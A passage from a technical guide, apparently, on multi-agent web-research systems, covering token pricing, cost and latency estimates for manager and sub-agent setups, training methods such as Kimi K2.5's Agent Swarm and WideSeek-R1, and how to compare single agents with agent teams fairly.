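| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 10.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3.00 | 3.75 from 12 January 2027 | 0.15 | 15.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompts up to 100,000 tokens | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The cache-write price for Fable 5.2 assumes Anthropic's usual 25% surcharge. Cached input still costs a tenth of the normal input price on Haiku, but it costs a fortieth on Fable 5.2 and a twentieth on the other models. These lower rates further reduce the cost of rereading a long context.

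OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $10 per 1,000 searches and also charge for the tokens in the results. Google charges $14 per 1,000 queries after 5,000 free ones a month, but doesn't charge for the tokens its search adds to the prompt. Anthropic's page-fetching tool has no fee beyond the tokens.

A full estimate also includes output tokens. On three demonstration questions that Li published with Anthropic's search harness, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote about 900 tokens per step, including its reasoning. The next table assumes 1,000 output tokens per step, one search for every two steps, and GPT-6.2 Astra's prices with caching. The manager's briefs and answer add 3,000 output tokens.

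| Item | Single loop, 40 steps | Four sub-agents, 10 steps each | Four sub-agents, 40 steps each |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input, written to the cache | $1.59 | $1.65 | $6.45 |
| Cached input | $1.23 | $0.27 | $4.93 |
| Output | $1.60 | $1.72 | $6.52 |
| Searches | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| **Total** | **$4.62** | **$3.84** | **$18.70** |

The ten-step sub-agents process about a quarter of the single loop's input but cost only 17% less. Delegation reduces only the cached input, which is the cheapest item, while new pages and output cost about the same in both arrangements. Without caching, the single loop would cost $27.72 and the sub-agent run $8.74. With Fable 5.2's lower price for cached input, they would cost $4.01 and $3.71.

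The proportions change again with a cheaper model, Haiku 5.5. The single loop would cost about 41 cents and the ten-step sub-agents about 25 cents, including 20 cents in search fees for each. Most of the remaining difference comes from Haiku's fivefold price increase for prompts over 100,000 tokens, which applies even to the cached part. The single loop crosses that threshold at its 26th call, while the sub-agents stay well below it.

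Comparisons that count tokens should specify whether they mean input, cached input or output. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) reports a pilot in which a single customer-service agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, input would make up 92% of that agent's token bill without caching. If nearly all of the input were cached, output would cost more than input.

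In the same study, a team of three agents with no spending limit at best matched the single agent, and its median token use was 5.5 times as high. Helping one customer leaves little work to divide among agents, so the result is better evidence about coordination overhead than about web search.

### Time and the critical path

How long the user waits depends on the critical path, which is the longest chain of steps that have to happen one after another. If the manager waits for every sub-agent in a round, the total is:

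time = manager's steps + longest sub-agent in round 1 + longest sub-agent in round 2 + …

*EffGen* (2026), which presents a framework for agents built on small models, uses the same calculation for a single round and adds 0.5 to 1.5 seconds to start the sub-agents and collect their results.

One of Li's runs took 56 seconds for four tool calls and an answer, or about 11 seconds a step. At ten seconds a step, the 40-step loop takes 400 seconds. If a manager instead uses four sub-agents that run in parallel for ten steps each, its own two turns take 20 seconds and the sub-agents take 100, so the user waits about 120 seconds.

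That assumes the sub-agents finish together, which they rarely do. If one takes 25 steps, the wait rises to 270 seconds. *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale* (2026) describes a tutoring system that runs three agents at once. Under moderate load, waiting for the slowest one made the parallel stage 27% to 37% longer than a typical agent's run. Those agents took only a few seconds each, and web searches probably vary more in length.

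Some harnesses limit how long the manager waits for all its sub-agents to finish. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a multi-agent research system, the default limit is 300 seconds.

Running more agents at once can also slow each of them down. On a standard pay-as-you-go service, the tutoring agents' response times roughly doubled as the number of simultaneous requests grew. Li warns that search tools have their own limits, and that exceeding them produces an error message inside the tool result rather than an ordinary API error. The model usually tries again, so the developer may see only a slow run or a poor score. Starting fewer searches at once fixes this.

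Parallel search can't speed up the answer to the chained question. A single loop takes five steps, or 50 seconds. With a manager, two sub-agents run one after the other for three steps each, and the manager takes three turns, for a total of nine steps, or 90 seconds. Only faster steps would reduce these times. Fable 5.2 has a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, which could cut the single loop to about 20 seconds if the tools sped up as much.

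Developers can also pay less if they accept a longer wait. OpenAI takes 30% off GPT-6.2 Astra's token prices for eligible background requests with a two-hour completion window. But a search with 40 steps, each sent as a separate request, could take more than three days.

### The price of duplicate work

Suppose the question still needs 40 different steps in total, but the sub-agents repeat some of each other's searches. The table shows the effect of each sub-agent taking more steps. The third column converts cached input, which is billed at a tenth of the full price, into the equivalent number of full-price tokens.

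| Arrangement | Input processed | With caching | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single loop, 40 steps | 3.24 million | 0.47 million | 400 seconds |
| Four sub-agents, 10 steps each | 0.85 million | 0.23 million | 120 seconds |
| Four sub-agents, 15 steps each | 1.87 million | 0.41 million | 170 seconds |
| Four sub-agents, 20 steps each | 3.29 million | 0.62 million | 220 seconds |
| Four sub-agents, 40 steps each | 12.97 million | 1.88 million | 420 seconds |

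If the sub-agents take 20 steps each, half of their work is duplicate. They still finish well before the single loop, but they no longer use fewer tokens, and with caching they cost about a third more. At 40 steps each, they are also slower than the single loop.

The parallelism gain that Gao and colleagues use in SwarmBench would not reveal this problem, because it divides the total time of all calls, including duplicates, by the time the run takes. With 10 steps per sub-agent, the calls total 420 seconds and the run takes 120, a gain of 3.5. With 20 steps each, the calls total 820 seconds and the run takes 220, so the gain rises to 3.7 even though the user waits 100 seconds longer. A developer should instead compare the run time with that of a single agent on the same question. In this example, the speed-up over a single agent falls from 3.3 to 1.8.

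### Measured costs per run

In June 2026 Li put the cost of running all 900 DeepSearchQA questions at a few hundred dollars, or about 33 cents a question if the total is $300. The 40-step loop in the worked example would cost $1.61 at Sonnet 5's current prices. Li's harness probably costs less because it keeps pages in a sandbox, so each step adds far fewer than 4,000 tokens, and because many questions need fewer than 40 steps.

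The cost can vary a lot between runs of the same question. Li asked twice which chief executive of the four largest American banks had held the job longest. One run made 4 tool calls and generated 3,842 tokens, while the other made 11 calls and generated 10,503. Both gave the right answer, Jamie Dimon. A developer should therefore run each test question several times before setting a price or a budget.

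Finished products can cost more. In an undated forum post, *Google Gemini Deep Research Costs*, a developer using the December 2025 preview of Google's agent reported paying around $200 a day for about 80 runs, or about $2.50 each. The prompts were simple, and the developer found no loop in the code that would explain the bill. This is one user's account, but the amount is plausible for an agent that makes dozens of searches. The developer also complained that Google didn't show token use during runs. Developers who build their own harness can log new, cached and output tokens separately for every agent, and see whether a high bill comes from long contexts, long answers or too many sub-agents.

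## Choosing and training models for manager and sub-agent

The manager and its sub-agents can run on different models, and a strong manager adds little to the total cost. In the worked example with four ten-step sub-agents, a run on GPT-6.2 Astra costs $3.84, of which the manager's two turns account for about 21 cents. Running the sub-agents on Claude Haiku 5.5 and keeping the manager on Astra would reduce the total to about 46 cents, including 20 cents in search fees. Moving only the manager to Haiku would reduce the original $3.84 to about $3.63.

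Pairing a stronger manager with a cheaper, weaker sub-agent is worthwhile only if the weaker model can do the sub-agent's work. Anthropic's Research system gave the manager the stronger model. Cai and colleagues tested this choice directly by changing the model in one role at a time.

### Where a larger model helps most

The system adds a separate answer writer to the manager and search sub-agents. The writer receives the question, the briefs and the findings, but not the manager's reasoning or the retrieved passages. It is always Qwen3-32B, so a change in the score has to come from the manager or the sub-agents.

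The test used 3,869 questions from five benchmarks, most of which need two or more facts to answer. Sub-agents searched a fixed Wikipedia collection. The manager could delegate in up to four rounds, and each sub-agent had three turns, enough for two searches and an answer. The table gives exact match, the share of answers that agree with the answer key word for word, averaged over four runs. The numbers in the Qwen3 names are billions of parameters.

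| Model | As manager, with Qwen3-1.7B sub-agents | As sub-agent, with a DeepSeek-V4-Flash manager |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.9% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.9% | 40.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.2% | 41.8% |

Replacing the weakest manager model with the strongest added 11.3 points, while the same change in the sub-agents added 2.6. The manager's model mattered least on PopQA, whose questions need only one fact and so require little planning. When a model graded whether answers were correct in meaning, the strongest manager raised the score by 6.9 points on PopQA and by 14.7 to 19.8 points on the other four benchmarks.

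A weak manager can lead to a wrong answer even when the sub-agent searches well, as happened with the chained question. Qwen3-1.7B, as manager, sent the sub-agent a request for Hugh's mother instead of his father, and the sub-agent correctly found Anne Livingstone. The manager then requested her parents, and the system answered "Helenor Hay", who was on the wrong side of the family. A larger sub-agent would have found the same facts, because the mistake was in the requests. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as manager, the same 1.7B sub-agent found everything needed for the right answer.

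The 11-point figure probably overstates the effect of planning skill. DeepSeek answered 36.7% of the questions exactly right without search, so stored knowledge may have helped it as manager to identify some of the people and places involved and choose what to request next. Among the Qwen3 models, going from 1.7B to 32B added 6.1 points for the manager and 1.3 for the sub-agent, so the gains were smaller but their ratio was similar.

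Sub-agents also matter more than the right-hand column suggests, because it shows them only under the strongest manager. When Cai and colleagues used Qwen3-14B in both roles, they got 36.6%, 4.3 points more than with the same manager and 1.7B sub-agents.

The sub-agents had easy tasks in this test. The manager's prompt limits each request to one attribute of one entity, such as the country an island belongs to, and forbids passing on the whole question. SearchSwarm's sub-agents get much broader tasks and up to 50 turns, and a 1.7B model might do badly there. Cai and colleagues say that their result may not hold on the open web.

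Some evidence from broader tasks suggests that using a weak manager may lower accuracy without saving money. Gao and colleagues tested ten managers on SwarmBench, giving each the same sub-agent models to choose from. Average accuracy ranged from 25.2 for Qwen3-30B-A3B to 50.5 for GPT-5.4. Qwen3-30B-A3B often cost more to run than the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and still did worse. Weak managers tended to need more exchanges and repeat work. Part of the difference may come from which sub-agent models each manager chose.

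### Testing the gain over a single agent

Cai and colleagues also compared their system with a single agent that searched and wrote its own answers. The manager and sub-agents scored 4.5 to 8.6 points higher on exact match than the single agent, using the same model. The last column below gives the difference in the judge's score.

| Model | Single agent | Manager and sub-agents | Gain, exact match | Gain, judge's score |
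|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20.2% | 27.9% | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.9% | 27.3% | 5.5 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 31.7% | 7.4 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.9% | 36.6% | 8.6 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.4% | 36.9% | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37.2% | 41.8% | 4.5 | 3.3 |

The comparison is unfair to the smaller models because a single Qwen3-4B agent had to write its own answer, while the divided system gave that job to a model eight times as large. This seems to have mattered a lot. The divided system's gain in the judge's scores was between 8.4 and 10.9 points when the writer was larger than the agent, but only 3.9 and 3.3 points when it wasn't.

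The Qwen3-32B row is the fairest comparison because both systems use that model throughout, but the divided system could still use more tokens, and Cai and colleagues didn't match the token budgets. On the questions they used to collect training data, the manager called a sub-agent about twice per question, and every call adds tokens for instructions and findings. Those questions took only two to four searches each, so a full context window is unlikely to explain why the single agent did worse.

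Another problem with the DeepSeek row is that the single agent with search scored 37.2%, only 0.6 points more than DeepSeek scored from memory. That agent seems to have used its search tool poorly, and a better-built single agent might have closed the gap.

In *WideSeek-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gain on the same five benchmarks. They ran an untrained Qwen3-4B alone and as a manager that directed sub-agents and wrote the final answer itself. Dividing the work raised the average judged score by about 3.6 points, compared with 8.4 for the same model in Cai and colleagues' test. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different question samples and prompts, but it fits the idea that the large writer produced much of the gain for small models. Dividing the work may add about four points on questions like these, but nobody has yet subtracted the effect of the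 extra tokens.

### Training a small sub-agent

The untrained 1.7B sub-agent almost never searched twice, which was a clear weakness. It ran a second search in only 11 of 6,348 calls. Its stronger teacher model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, searched again in 40% of calls, usually because the first results didn't contain the answer.

Cai and colleagues trained the small model to imitate selected runs. They gave the same requests to the teacher and the student, and kept correct one-search runs from either so that the student wouldn't lose what it could already do. For two-search runs, they had the teacher try again with only one search allowed, and kept the original run only if that attempt failed. This removed runs whose second search wasn't needed. The final training set had just 2,168 examples.

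With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as manager, the trained 1.7B sub-agent scored 41.8%, the same as DeepSeek-V4-Flash as sub-agent, and used 37% fewer sub-agent tokens (4,758 compared with 7,577). Their scores were also similar with GLM-5.1, a manager the small model hadn't trained with: 42.5% for the small model and 42.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Cai and colleagues found that an existing search agent did not do as well without new training. They tested an 8B model trained with the Search-R1 method, which uses reinforcement learning on complete multi-step questions. Its judged score was 54.6%, below the 57.4% of the untrained 1.7B model, and it used 2.2 times as many tokens as the trained version of that smaller model.

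They attribute this to the model's training. Search-R1 training rewards an agent for planning and answering a whole question. If a manager asks such an agent only for Hugh Montgomerie's father, it may make its own plan and keep searching after it has found the name. Its training questions were also longer and more complicated than the requests a manager sends.

The same model scored 41.5% on exact match, nearly as high as the best sub-agents, so the evidence against it is less clear than its judged score suggests. Its training on short reference answers may have taught it to word its findings like an answer key. The extra tokens it uses are a more reliable reason to avoid it than its judged score.

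### Who gets the credit

Cai and colleagues trained their sub-agent by imitation, and SearchSwarm's developers trained both the manager and the sub-agent that way. Reinforcement learning lets a system find ways of dividing the work that don't appear in any recorded run, but it requires a way to tell which decisions to reward.

For a single agent, every output in a successful attempt gets the same credit, and over many attempts good decisions get more credit than bad ones. Credit is much noisier for a team. Suppose a manager divides the broad question among 13 sub-agents, 12 of them return correct boards, and one invents a director. If only a perfect table earns a reward, the attempt earns nothing, and training makes the 12 good searches less likely along with the bad one. If the manager instead notices the invented director and removes it, the reward reinforces the invention as well as the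 correction.

Training only the planning model, as most researchers did in 2025, avoids the problem. Li and colleagues explain that it also keeps the runs shorter and less varied, which gives a cleaner training signal. But a model trained that way gets no practice at writing briefs or judging another agent's findings.

A second difficulty with delegation is that an untrained manager is bad at it. Suppose a model succeeds in 40% of attempts when it works alone but only 30% when it delegates, because its briefs are still poor. Training on those results would teach it to delegate less, so its briefs would never improve. The Kimi K2.5 report calls this serial collapse.

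Rewarding the manager for each sub-agent it starts would keep it delegating, but it could then earn the reward by starting sub-agents that contribute nothing. This is called spurious parallelism.

### Kimi K2.5's Agent Swarm

Kimi K2.5 is an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026. In its Agent Swarm mode, the model acts as a manager that can create sub-agents, give each one its own instructions and run them in parallel. The manager can also search and read pages itself. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes how the model was trained to do this.

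They handle the credit problem by training only the manager, while the sub-agents run on fixed earlier versions of the model. Training treats the sub-agents' findings as part of the manager's environment, like results from a search tool, so a sub-agent's mistake can't change how sub-agents behave. The manager still receives a poor reward when a sub-agent fails, but it can learn to write a clearer brief or check the result. To save computation, the team started with small sub-agents and moved to larger ones later.

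The reward has three parts:

reward = *λ*₁ · (starting sub-agents) + *λ*₂ · (share of sub-tasks finished) + (quality of the answer)

The first part counters serial collapse. In the example above, a bonus of 0.2 for delegating would raise its average reward from 0.3 to 0.5, above the 0.4 for working alone, so the manager would practice delegating. The second part counters spurious parallelism, because starting sub-agents that don't complete their tasks earns less. A manager could still collect both bonuses by assigning many trivial tasks, so the team gradually reduced *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ to zero, and by the end of training the reward depended only on the answer.

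The tasks also favour delegation, although their instructions don't mention it. Many involve more searches or longer documents than one agent can get through within its step limit. The limit counts only critical steps, those on the critical path, so only the longest-running sub-agent in each round adds to the total. This gives the manager a reason to divide the work evenly but not to save money, since an extra sub-agent that repeats another's search adds nothing to the count.

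The table shows the published scores. WideSearch scores are for single table entries. The last row is a test that Moonshot itself designed to reward parallel work.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Single agent, discarding its context when full | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | Not reported | 79.0 |
| In-house Swarm Bench | 41.6 | Not reported | 58.3 |

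The Kimi Team report that the swarm scored 17.8 points higher on BrowseComp than a single agent that failed whenever its context overflowed. Having the single agent discard its context instead recovers 14.3 of those points. The remaining 3.5 points are about two standard errors if the two scores are independent, so the swarm probably has a small advantage. The single agent also had no context management on WideSearch, so context overflow may explain some of the swarm's 6.3-point gain there.

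The swarm also had a large budget on BrowseComp, with up to 15 steps for the manager and 100 for each sub-agent. The Kimi Team show that the swarm needed fewer critical steps than the agent that discarded its context, but critical steps measure waiting time and leave out most of the parallel work.

Speed is the clearer benefit. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent, and the advantage was greatest for the highest scores.

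The manager's learned skills may depend on the sub-agents and harness it trained with. Kimi K2.5 came ninth out of ten on the WideSearch tasks in SwarmBench, where it had to direct other companies' models and had no tools of its own. A developer who wants to use a trained manager with different sub-agents should test the combination first.

Kimi K2.6 followed in April 2026. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* describes the same training method with a larger swarm of up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps, of which the manager takes 15. According to the software vendor Verdent, K2.5 was limited to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps, and the K2.6 swarm scored 86.3 on BrowseComp. The Decoder lists 83.2 for K2.6 in general, so the swarm's lead was again about three points. K2.6 without a swarm also scored higher than K2.5 with one.

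In July 2026 Moonshot moved to K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with about one trillion for K2.5 (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*, 2026). Moonshot trained it with contexts of up to a million tokens, and it scored 91.2 on BrowseComp, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. A larger context window removes one reason to delegate to sub-agents, though it doesn't make a long search any faster.

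### Training both roles together

WideSeek-R1 takes the opposite approach to the credit problem and trains both the manager and the sub-agents. One four-billion-parameter model, based on Qwen3-4B, fills both roles, with separate contexts. The manager's only tool starts up to ten sub-agents at a time, and the manager waits for all of them to finish before continuing.

For each question, the system makes several complete attempts, and Xu and colleagues score each final table. To calculate an attempt's advantage, they subtract the group's average score, as in Tongyi's training, but also divide the difference by the group's standard deviation. Every agent in an attempt receives the same advantage for everything it wrote, regardless of how much it contributed to the result.

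Two safeguards limit the damage. Training averages over the agents in each attempt, so an attempt with 40 sub-agents has no more influence than one with four. Without this averaging, the manager tended to keep starting sub-agents that didn't improve the answer. When the final answer has a valid format, training also leaves out sub-agents that exceeded their turn or context limits, so they get no credit for a table that others completed. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the system still can't distinguish a bad brief from a bad search.

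Another way to discourage useless work is to penalize token use. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) train teams without a manager and also give every member the same reward. A successful team loses up to a quarter of its reward, depending on how much of its token allowance it used, and a failed team gets nothing, however few tokens it used. When they rewarded each agent only for its own success, cooperation suffered, since an agent gained nothing by using tokens to help a teammate. The tasks were collecting numbers from teammates and exploring a maze, so the results may not carry over to web research.

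On WideSearch, WideSeek-R1 scored 40.0 for single table entries. The same base model trained as a single agent scored 28.1.

| Qwen3-4B | Single agent | Manager and sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.1 | 31.2 |
| After training | 28.1 | 40.0 |

Training helped both arrangements by similar amounts, and delegation was already 11.1 points ahead before training. Training made a clearer difference when the manager ran many sub-agents at once. With ten sub-agents in a round, the untrained model's score began to fall, probably because it couldn't reconcile so many conflicting findings, while the trained model's score kept rising.

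After training, the manager and its sub-agents averaged 91 turns and 84 searches per task, while the single agent averaged 7 turns and fewer than 4 searches. The single agent was allowed 50 turns but usually stopped long before that. A table with dozens of rows needs more than four searches, so the 11.9-point difference may be largely due to the single agent stopping so early.

Training both roles is expensive even for a small model. The training took about 3,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, plus 20,000 table-filling tasks that cost roughly ten cents each to generate. An equal mix of these tasks and ordinary short-answer questions worked better than either kind alone.

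Xu and colleagues also tested the trained model in one role at a time, with the untrained model in the other. A trained manager and trained sub-agents helped about equally with single entries, but trained sub-agents helped more with complete rows. Cai and colleagues instead found that the manager mattered about four times as much as the sub-agents, but Xu and colleagues changed the training and kept the model size the same.

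The questions also differed. Answering the chained question depends on the manager asking for the father first. Even a weak manager can work through the list of companies in the broad question, but a sub-agent that misses one director gets that company's row wrong. A developer who mainly has broad questions should therefore check the sub-agents' accuracy before moving them to the cheapest model.

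## Testing one arrangement against another

Most comparisons of single agents with managers change something besides the arrangement. Anthropic's 90.2% gain came with several times as many tokens, SearchSwarm's runs with and without delegation used different sets of questions, and Cai and colleagues often gave their divided system a larger model to write its answers. Any of these differences could have raised the score even if delegation had no effect.

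### What a fair test keeps the same

A fair comparison gives both arrangements the same model, tools and documents. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues compared two systems on questions about software code, using four language models. A single agent that searched a ready-made index got 65.2% right. A manager whose sub-agent explored the files with text-search commands got 46.2%, and each correct answer cost more than twice as much. But the systems used different search tools, so delegation may explain only part of the 19-point gap. It probably explains some of the gap, because 41.8% of the delegating system's failures occurred at the handover between manager and sub-agent, usually resulting in a fluent, confident but wrong answer.

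Details of the harness can matter just as much. Changing how Hugging Face's agents wrote their actions moved their GAIA score by 22 points, more than most gains developers credit to delegation. Comparing GAIA scores from two developers is therefore a poor way to judge an arrangement, even if both systems run the same model.

The single agent should also be a strong baseline, with context management and, if the team gets several attempts, several attempts of its own. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reviewed nine studies of multi-agent systems, which had often compared a team with one model answering once. Among the comparisons that could be checked against a stronger baseline, the team had won 123. In 53 of those, its lead disappeared when the single model answered several times and the results were combined.

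One experiment in that review shows how this happens. Averaged over 14 pairs of models and benchmarks, a single run got 67.0% right, a majority vote over five agents' first answers got 74.7%, and the same five agents got 71.5% after debating. The debate made the result worse, but compared with the single run alone, it would seem to add 4.5 points. Voting works only when the answers are short enough to compare, so it wouldn't help with a long report.

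Small tests can also mislead, since a five-point lead in one run of 100 questions could easily be chance. It helps to run each question several times and to compare the two systems question by question.

### Choosing what the budget counts

A test that gives both arrangements the same budget has to specify what the budget counts, and that choice can determine which arrangement wins. The table shows how many steps each sub-agent could take under a matched budget. It uses the 40-step loop and the four sub-agents from the cost estimates, with 1,000 output tokens per step and GPT-6.2 Astra's prices.

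| What is equal | Single loop | Each sub-agent | All four sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 40 steps | 9 steps | 36 steps |
| Search steps | 40 steps | 10 steps | 40 steps |
| Money, with caching | 40 steps | 12 steps | 48 steps |
| Total tokens | 40 steps | 20 steps | 80 steps |
| Waiting time | 40 steps | 38 steps | 152 steps |

The team can search twice as much when total tokens are held equal, and almost four times as much when waiting time is held equal. Moonshot's count of critical steps for its Agent Swarm is close to a measure of waiting time.

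Matching total tokens can also favour the single agent. If the instructions are long and each agent does little work, most of the team's budget goes on reading copies of the same prompt. Yang and Shi therefore matched output tokens in their customer-service test.

No test can make everything equal at once, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a one-sided rule. The tester lists the resources that matter before seeing any results. They can include thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent attempts and tool calls. The result then falls into one of three groups:

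- If the team wins against a single agent that used at least as much of each listed resource, it has a real gain over that agent.
- If a single agent that used no more than the team does at least as well, the test rules out a gain from coordination.
- Otherwise, the result is undetermined.

By this rule, Anthropic's 90.2% is undetermined if tokens are on the list.

### Kim and colleagues' 260 configurations

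The largest controlled comparison is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They gave the same prompts and tools to five arrangements:

- a single agent;
- a manager with three sub-agents;
- three agents that discuss the problem with each other;
- three unconnected agents, whose outputs the system joins without comparing them;
- a hybrid, in which a manager's sub-agents can also exchange messages.

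*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) described an earlier version with 180 configurations. The later version has 260, covering six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One model was no longer available for the last two benchmarks.

The table gives the single agent's average score and the relative change for three of the other arrangements. A change of +80.8% on financial analysis means the average rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

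| Benchmark | Single agent | Manager | Peer discussion | Unconnected agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | Not stated | +1.7% |

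On BrowseComp-Plus, the only web-research benchmark of the six, adding a manager made practically no difference. Peer discussion added 2.9 percentage points, which is small for a test with 100 questions per configuration, although averaging over nine models makes the result more reliable. The unconnected agents did badly partly because nothing compared their answers, so their result is not evidence against making several attempts and voting on the answer.

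The logs contain a likely explanation for why the results on financial analysis differed so much from those on planning. In financial analysis, a single agent worked through merger news and company filings one after another and didn't cover enough of them. The manager gave news, filings and the effect on operations to different sub-agents and then combined their findings. In the Minecraft planning task, a single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the material and crafting the item. The manager assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and only a third agent did any necessary work.

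### What the coordination cost

Kim and colleagues express coordination overhead as a percentage of the single agent's work. The percentages match the increase in turns, or rounds of reasoning and response.

| Arrangement | Turns per task | Overhead | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | None | 46.6% |
| Unconnected agents | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Peer discussion | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
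| Manager | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

The manager took almost four times as many turns as the single agent to achieve the same average success. It had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens.

The best-known number from the paper is that unconnected agents amplify errors 17.2 times. This is an estimate, based on the tokens in the logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not of the increase in wrong answers. The unconnected agents failed on 63.0% of tasks, about 1.2 times the single agent's 53.4%. The estimate for the manager is 4.4, but the manager failed at almost the same rate as the single agent.

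The budgets weren't as equal as the design suggests. Kim and colleagues report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for every arrangement, but Yang and Shi point out that the paper doesn't describe the harness enforcing a token limit during a run. The single agent was also limited to 10 steps, while the manager could run five rounds in which three sub-agents took three steps each, for a total of 45.

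Ten steps is very few for this benchmark. In Liu and Zhu's tests on BrowseComp-Plus, models ran a median of 14 to 33 searches per question, so the limit probably stopped many single agents too early. The sub-agents had even fewer steps per round, but the manager could send them out again, which makes it more surprising that adding a manager did not improve results on web research.

### The 45% threshold

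The main practical result from Kim and colleagues is that extra agents tend to help if a single agent succeeds on less than about 45% of tasks and to hurt if it succeeds on more. The idea is that a strong single agent leaves few errors for the others to correct, while the coordination overhead stays the same.

The number comes from an equation that predicts a system's score from 19 terms. Two of them determine the threshold:

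0.040 · *A* − 0.236 · *S* · *A*

Here *A* depends on the number of agents and *S* is the single agent's score, both measured in standard deviations from the average. The terms cancel when *S* = 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17. The authors convert this to a success rate of roughly 45%.

The position of the threshold is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the second coefficient is exactly right, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

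It's also unclear whether the effect would hold for other benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues accounted for the similarity of results from the same benchmark, the evidence for the second coefficient weakened from p = 0.004 to p = 0.105. They call saturation their most robust finding, but the term that passed this stricter test is the single agent's score on its own. That result shows that tasks easy for one agent also tend to be easy for a team, which doesn't imply a threshold.

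The equation as a whole explains only about 37% of the variation in held-out scores (a cross-validated *R*² of 0.373). A simpler version, with only model strength, number of tools and number of agents, explains 36%. The full equation is more useful for ranking, since it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, but those came from the same six benchmarks as the data used to fit it.

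In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the Nature Machine Intelligence version of their paper, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. They report that the threshold correctly predicted the effect of coordination in 15 of 16 validation configurations (94%).

That support is weaker than it sounds, because each of the 16 results used only 20 tasks, which left the individual scores uncertain by about 20 points either way. Yang and Shi simulated a test of this size. With a real decline built in, 15 of the 16 results came out right only 4% of the time, compared with 1% when there was no decline. The result therefore favours the rule, but it also involved some luck.

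### A baseline that exaggerates the gain

Yang and Shi also describe a statistical problem with any rule of this kind. If a single agent has an unlucky run, its score is too low, which makes the team's gain over it look too large. Low scores will therefore go with large gains even if extra agents help equally everywhere.

Suppose *β* is the true effect of the single agent's ability on the gain, and *λ* is the share of the variation in its measured scores that reflects real differences in ability. A simple comparison then finds a slope of:

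*λβ* − (1 − *λ*)

If ability has no effect on the gain, *β* is zero. With *λ* = 0.8, the comparison still finds a slope of −0.2, so a score 10 points lower seems to bring a gain 2 points higher. To avoid this, the tester can measure the single agent's ability on one set of tasks and the gain on another.

Yang and Shi ran a preregistered test of the 45% rule in customer service. A manager with two helpers did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and task type that passed their basic checks, and tied in the other. The team scored 13 and 22 points lower in the two combinations where the single agent was clearly below 45%, which is where the rule predicts that a team will help.

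But the team had a serious fault. The manager gave orders without seeing the tool definitions, and the harness carried out only about a quarter of the record changes exactly as the manager ordered them. The test shows that a team isn't always worthwhile when a single agent scores low, but not how a better-built team would have done.

### Newer models on BrowseComp-Plus

The nine models in the main experiment include GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025, along with smaller and older ones. Kim and colleagues later tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus.

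| Arrangement | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 45% | 36% | 34% |
| Manager | 48% | 44% | 48% |
| Peer discussion | 48% | 50% | 40% |
| Unconnected agents | 35% | 40% | 36% |
| Hybrid | 39% | 44% | 40% |

Here the manager was ahead by 3, 8 and 14 points, more than the 0.2% average for the older models. The gains were largest for the models with the weakest single agents, as the rule predicts, but an unlucky single-agent run would produce the same pattern. If each score is again based on 100 questions, its standard error is about 5 points, so only the 14-point lead is clearly more than chance.

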